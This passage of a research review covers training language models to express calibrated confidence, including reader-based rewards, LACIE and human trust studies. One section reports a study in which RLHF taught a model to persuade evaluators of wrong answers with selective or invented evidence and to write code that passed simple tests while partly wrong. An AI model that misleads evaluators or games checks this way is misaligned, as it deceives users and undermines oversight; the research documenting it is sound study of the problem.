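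Band and colleagues turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph, such as one about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. A model acting as the reader then used the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer. Apart from some technical adjustments, the reward was

reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

Suppose the writer's knowledge justifies 60% confidence in *Treasure Island* and 40% in *Kidnapped*. If the paragraph conveys those figures, the average reward is 0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4), or about −0.67. If it presents *Treasure Island* as certain, the reward is 0 when that is right. When it is wrong, the reader gives the true answer almost no probability. The researchers set the minimum at 0.0001, which gives a reward of −9.2, so the average reward for presenting *Treasure Island* as certain is about −3.7.

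This is the logarithmic score. The writer gains only when the reader gives more probability to the true answer, so the score does not reward deliberate errors here, although it can when a model rates its own answer.

Before applying the reward, the researchers trained the model, Llama 2 7B, to express confidence in a paragraph. They sampled eight paragraphs on each topic and had Claude 2 merge them into one summary, with confidence levels based on how many of the eight included each claim. They then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. The trained model could attach a different confidence level to each claim. In a short biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, for example, it gave one claim 75% confidence and another 50%.

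Human readers judged paragraphs on about 1,000 questions:

| Training | Readers' top answer was right | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Summaries with confidence levels | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Summaries, then the reader-based reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement came from the summaries. The model trained for factual accuracy expressed no doubt, so readers treated its claims as certain, and its calibration error equaled its error rate. The reader-based reward reduced calibration error further, though by a smaller amount, and recovered the lost accuracy.

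The benefits extended to tasks outside the training but were smaller there. With a model as the reader, calibration error on biomedical questions was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the model trained for factual accuracy. For biographies, it was 0.27, compared with 0.60.

### Whether a model can stand in for a human listener

Both methods train on a model's reactions because collecting thousands of human reactions would be slow and expensive. People may react differently from the model. Both studies tested this with human participants, but under conditions that made the participants resemble the model.

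LACIE's annotators, like its listener, had to judge answers they did not know and could not check. Band and colleagues told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. They chose 15 readers who had done well on unambiguous examples, then dropped five whose later judgments agreed poorly with Claude's. Their results show that careful, literal readers can tell how confident the model is from its text. Ordinary users may skim, use their own knowledge or, as with Japanese hedges, read expressions of doubt partly as politeness.

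Model listeners may also be too sensitive to hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that models used to grade answers, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty instead of grading only on correctness. If a listener rejects every answer with a mild hedge, the speaker will learn that a mild hedge is enough to stop the listener from relying on a wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the wrong medical answers that began with a hedge.

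*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a newer study of a different skill, suggests that training with simulated users can work even when the simulation is imperfect. An assistant learned from simulated users how to ask clarifying questions, and some of what it learned carried over to real people. However, real people answered fewer questions than the researchers had expected from the simulation. The researchers suspect that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough.

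### How people adapt over repeated use

Training sets how a model words its answers, but users can change how they interpret that wording as they learn how often the model is right. Neither LACIE nor Band and colleagues' method has been tested for this change. The best evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which the researchers took common phrases from existing models and chose which answers they appeared with.

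Three groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of the trivia game and learned after each round whether they had made the right decision. In the first group, confident wording always came with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones, and people made the right decision 97% of the time. The second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, even though the wording in those 30 rounds was always accurate. The third group saw five doubtful right answers instead. They made the right decision in 66% of the first 20 rounds but in 98% of the next 30.

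A few confident errors therefore did more lasting damage to trust than a few unnecessary hedges, which supports ranking confident errors last, as LACIE does. Thirty further rounds are too few to show that the damage is irreparable, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe it. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.

### Whether the speaker learns to persuade

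A model rewarded for acceptance might learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where they used ordinary rewards for approval to train a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, while its accuracy barely changed. Some of the trained model's arguments used selective or invented evidence.

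In a programming task, the evaluators' rate of false approvals rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests even when partly wrong.

LACIE guards against this by ranking an accepted wrong answer below every other outcome, and people accepted fewer wrong answers in its human test. But the method checks only the short answer in each reply. The original models sometimes supported their answers with invented stories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the theater. A reply with such a story still counts as a success if the answer is right and the listener accepts it.

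The trained Mistral-7B used more detail in its right answers, and sometimes a more forceful tone. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly with 100% confidence and added, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this annoying. The greater danger is that the same tone and detail could make the model's errors more convincing on subjects where it is often confident but wrong. The human test covered only trivia, so it does not address this risk.

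### Human tests since 2024

Few human tests of models trained to communicate confidence have appeared since these two.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) suggests what such tests might find, though it studied a simpler kind of AI, a classifier, which sorts cases into categories. People's decisions followed the classifier's probabilities more closely only when the researchers both calibrated them and adjusted the displayed figures using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities. People's reported trust in the model did not change.

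The adjustment takes the listener into account without retraining the model, but a figure altered to correct for people's usual misjudgments will mislead anyone who reads it literally.
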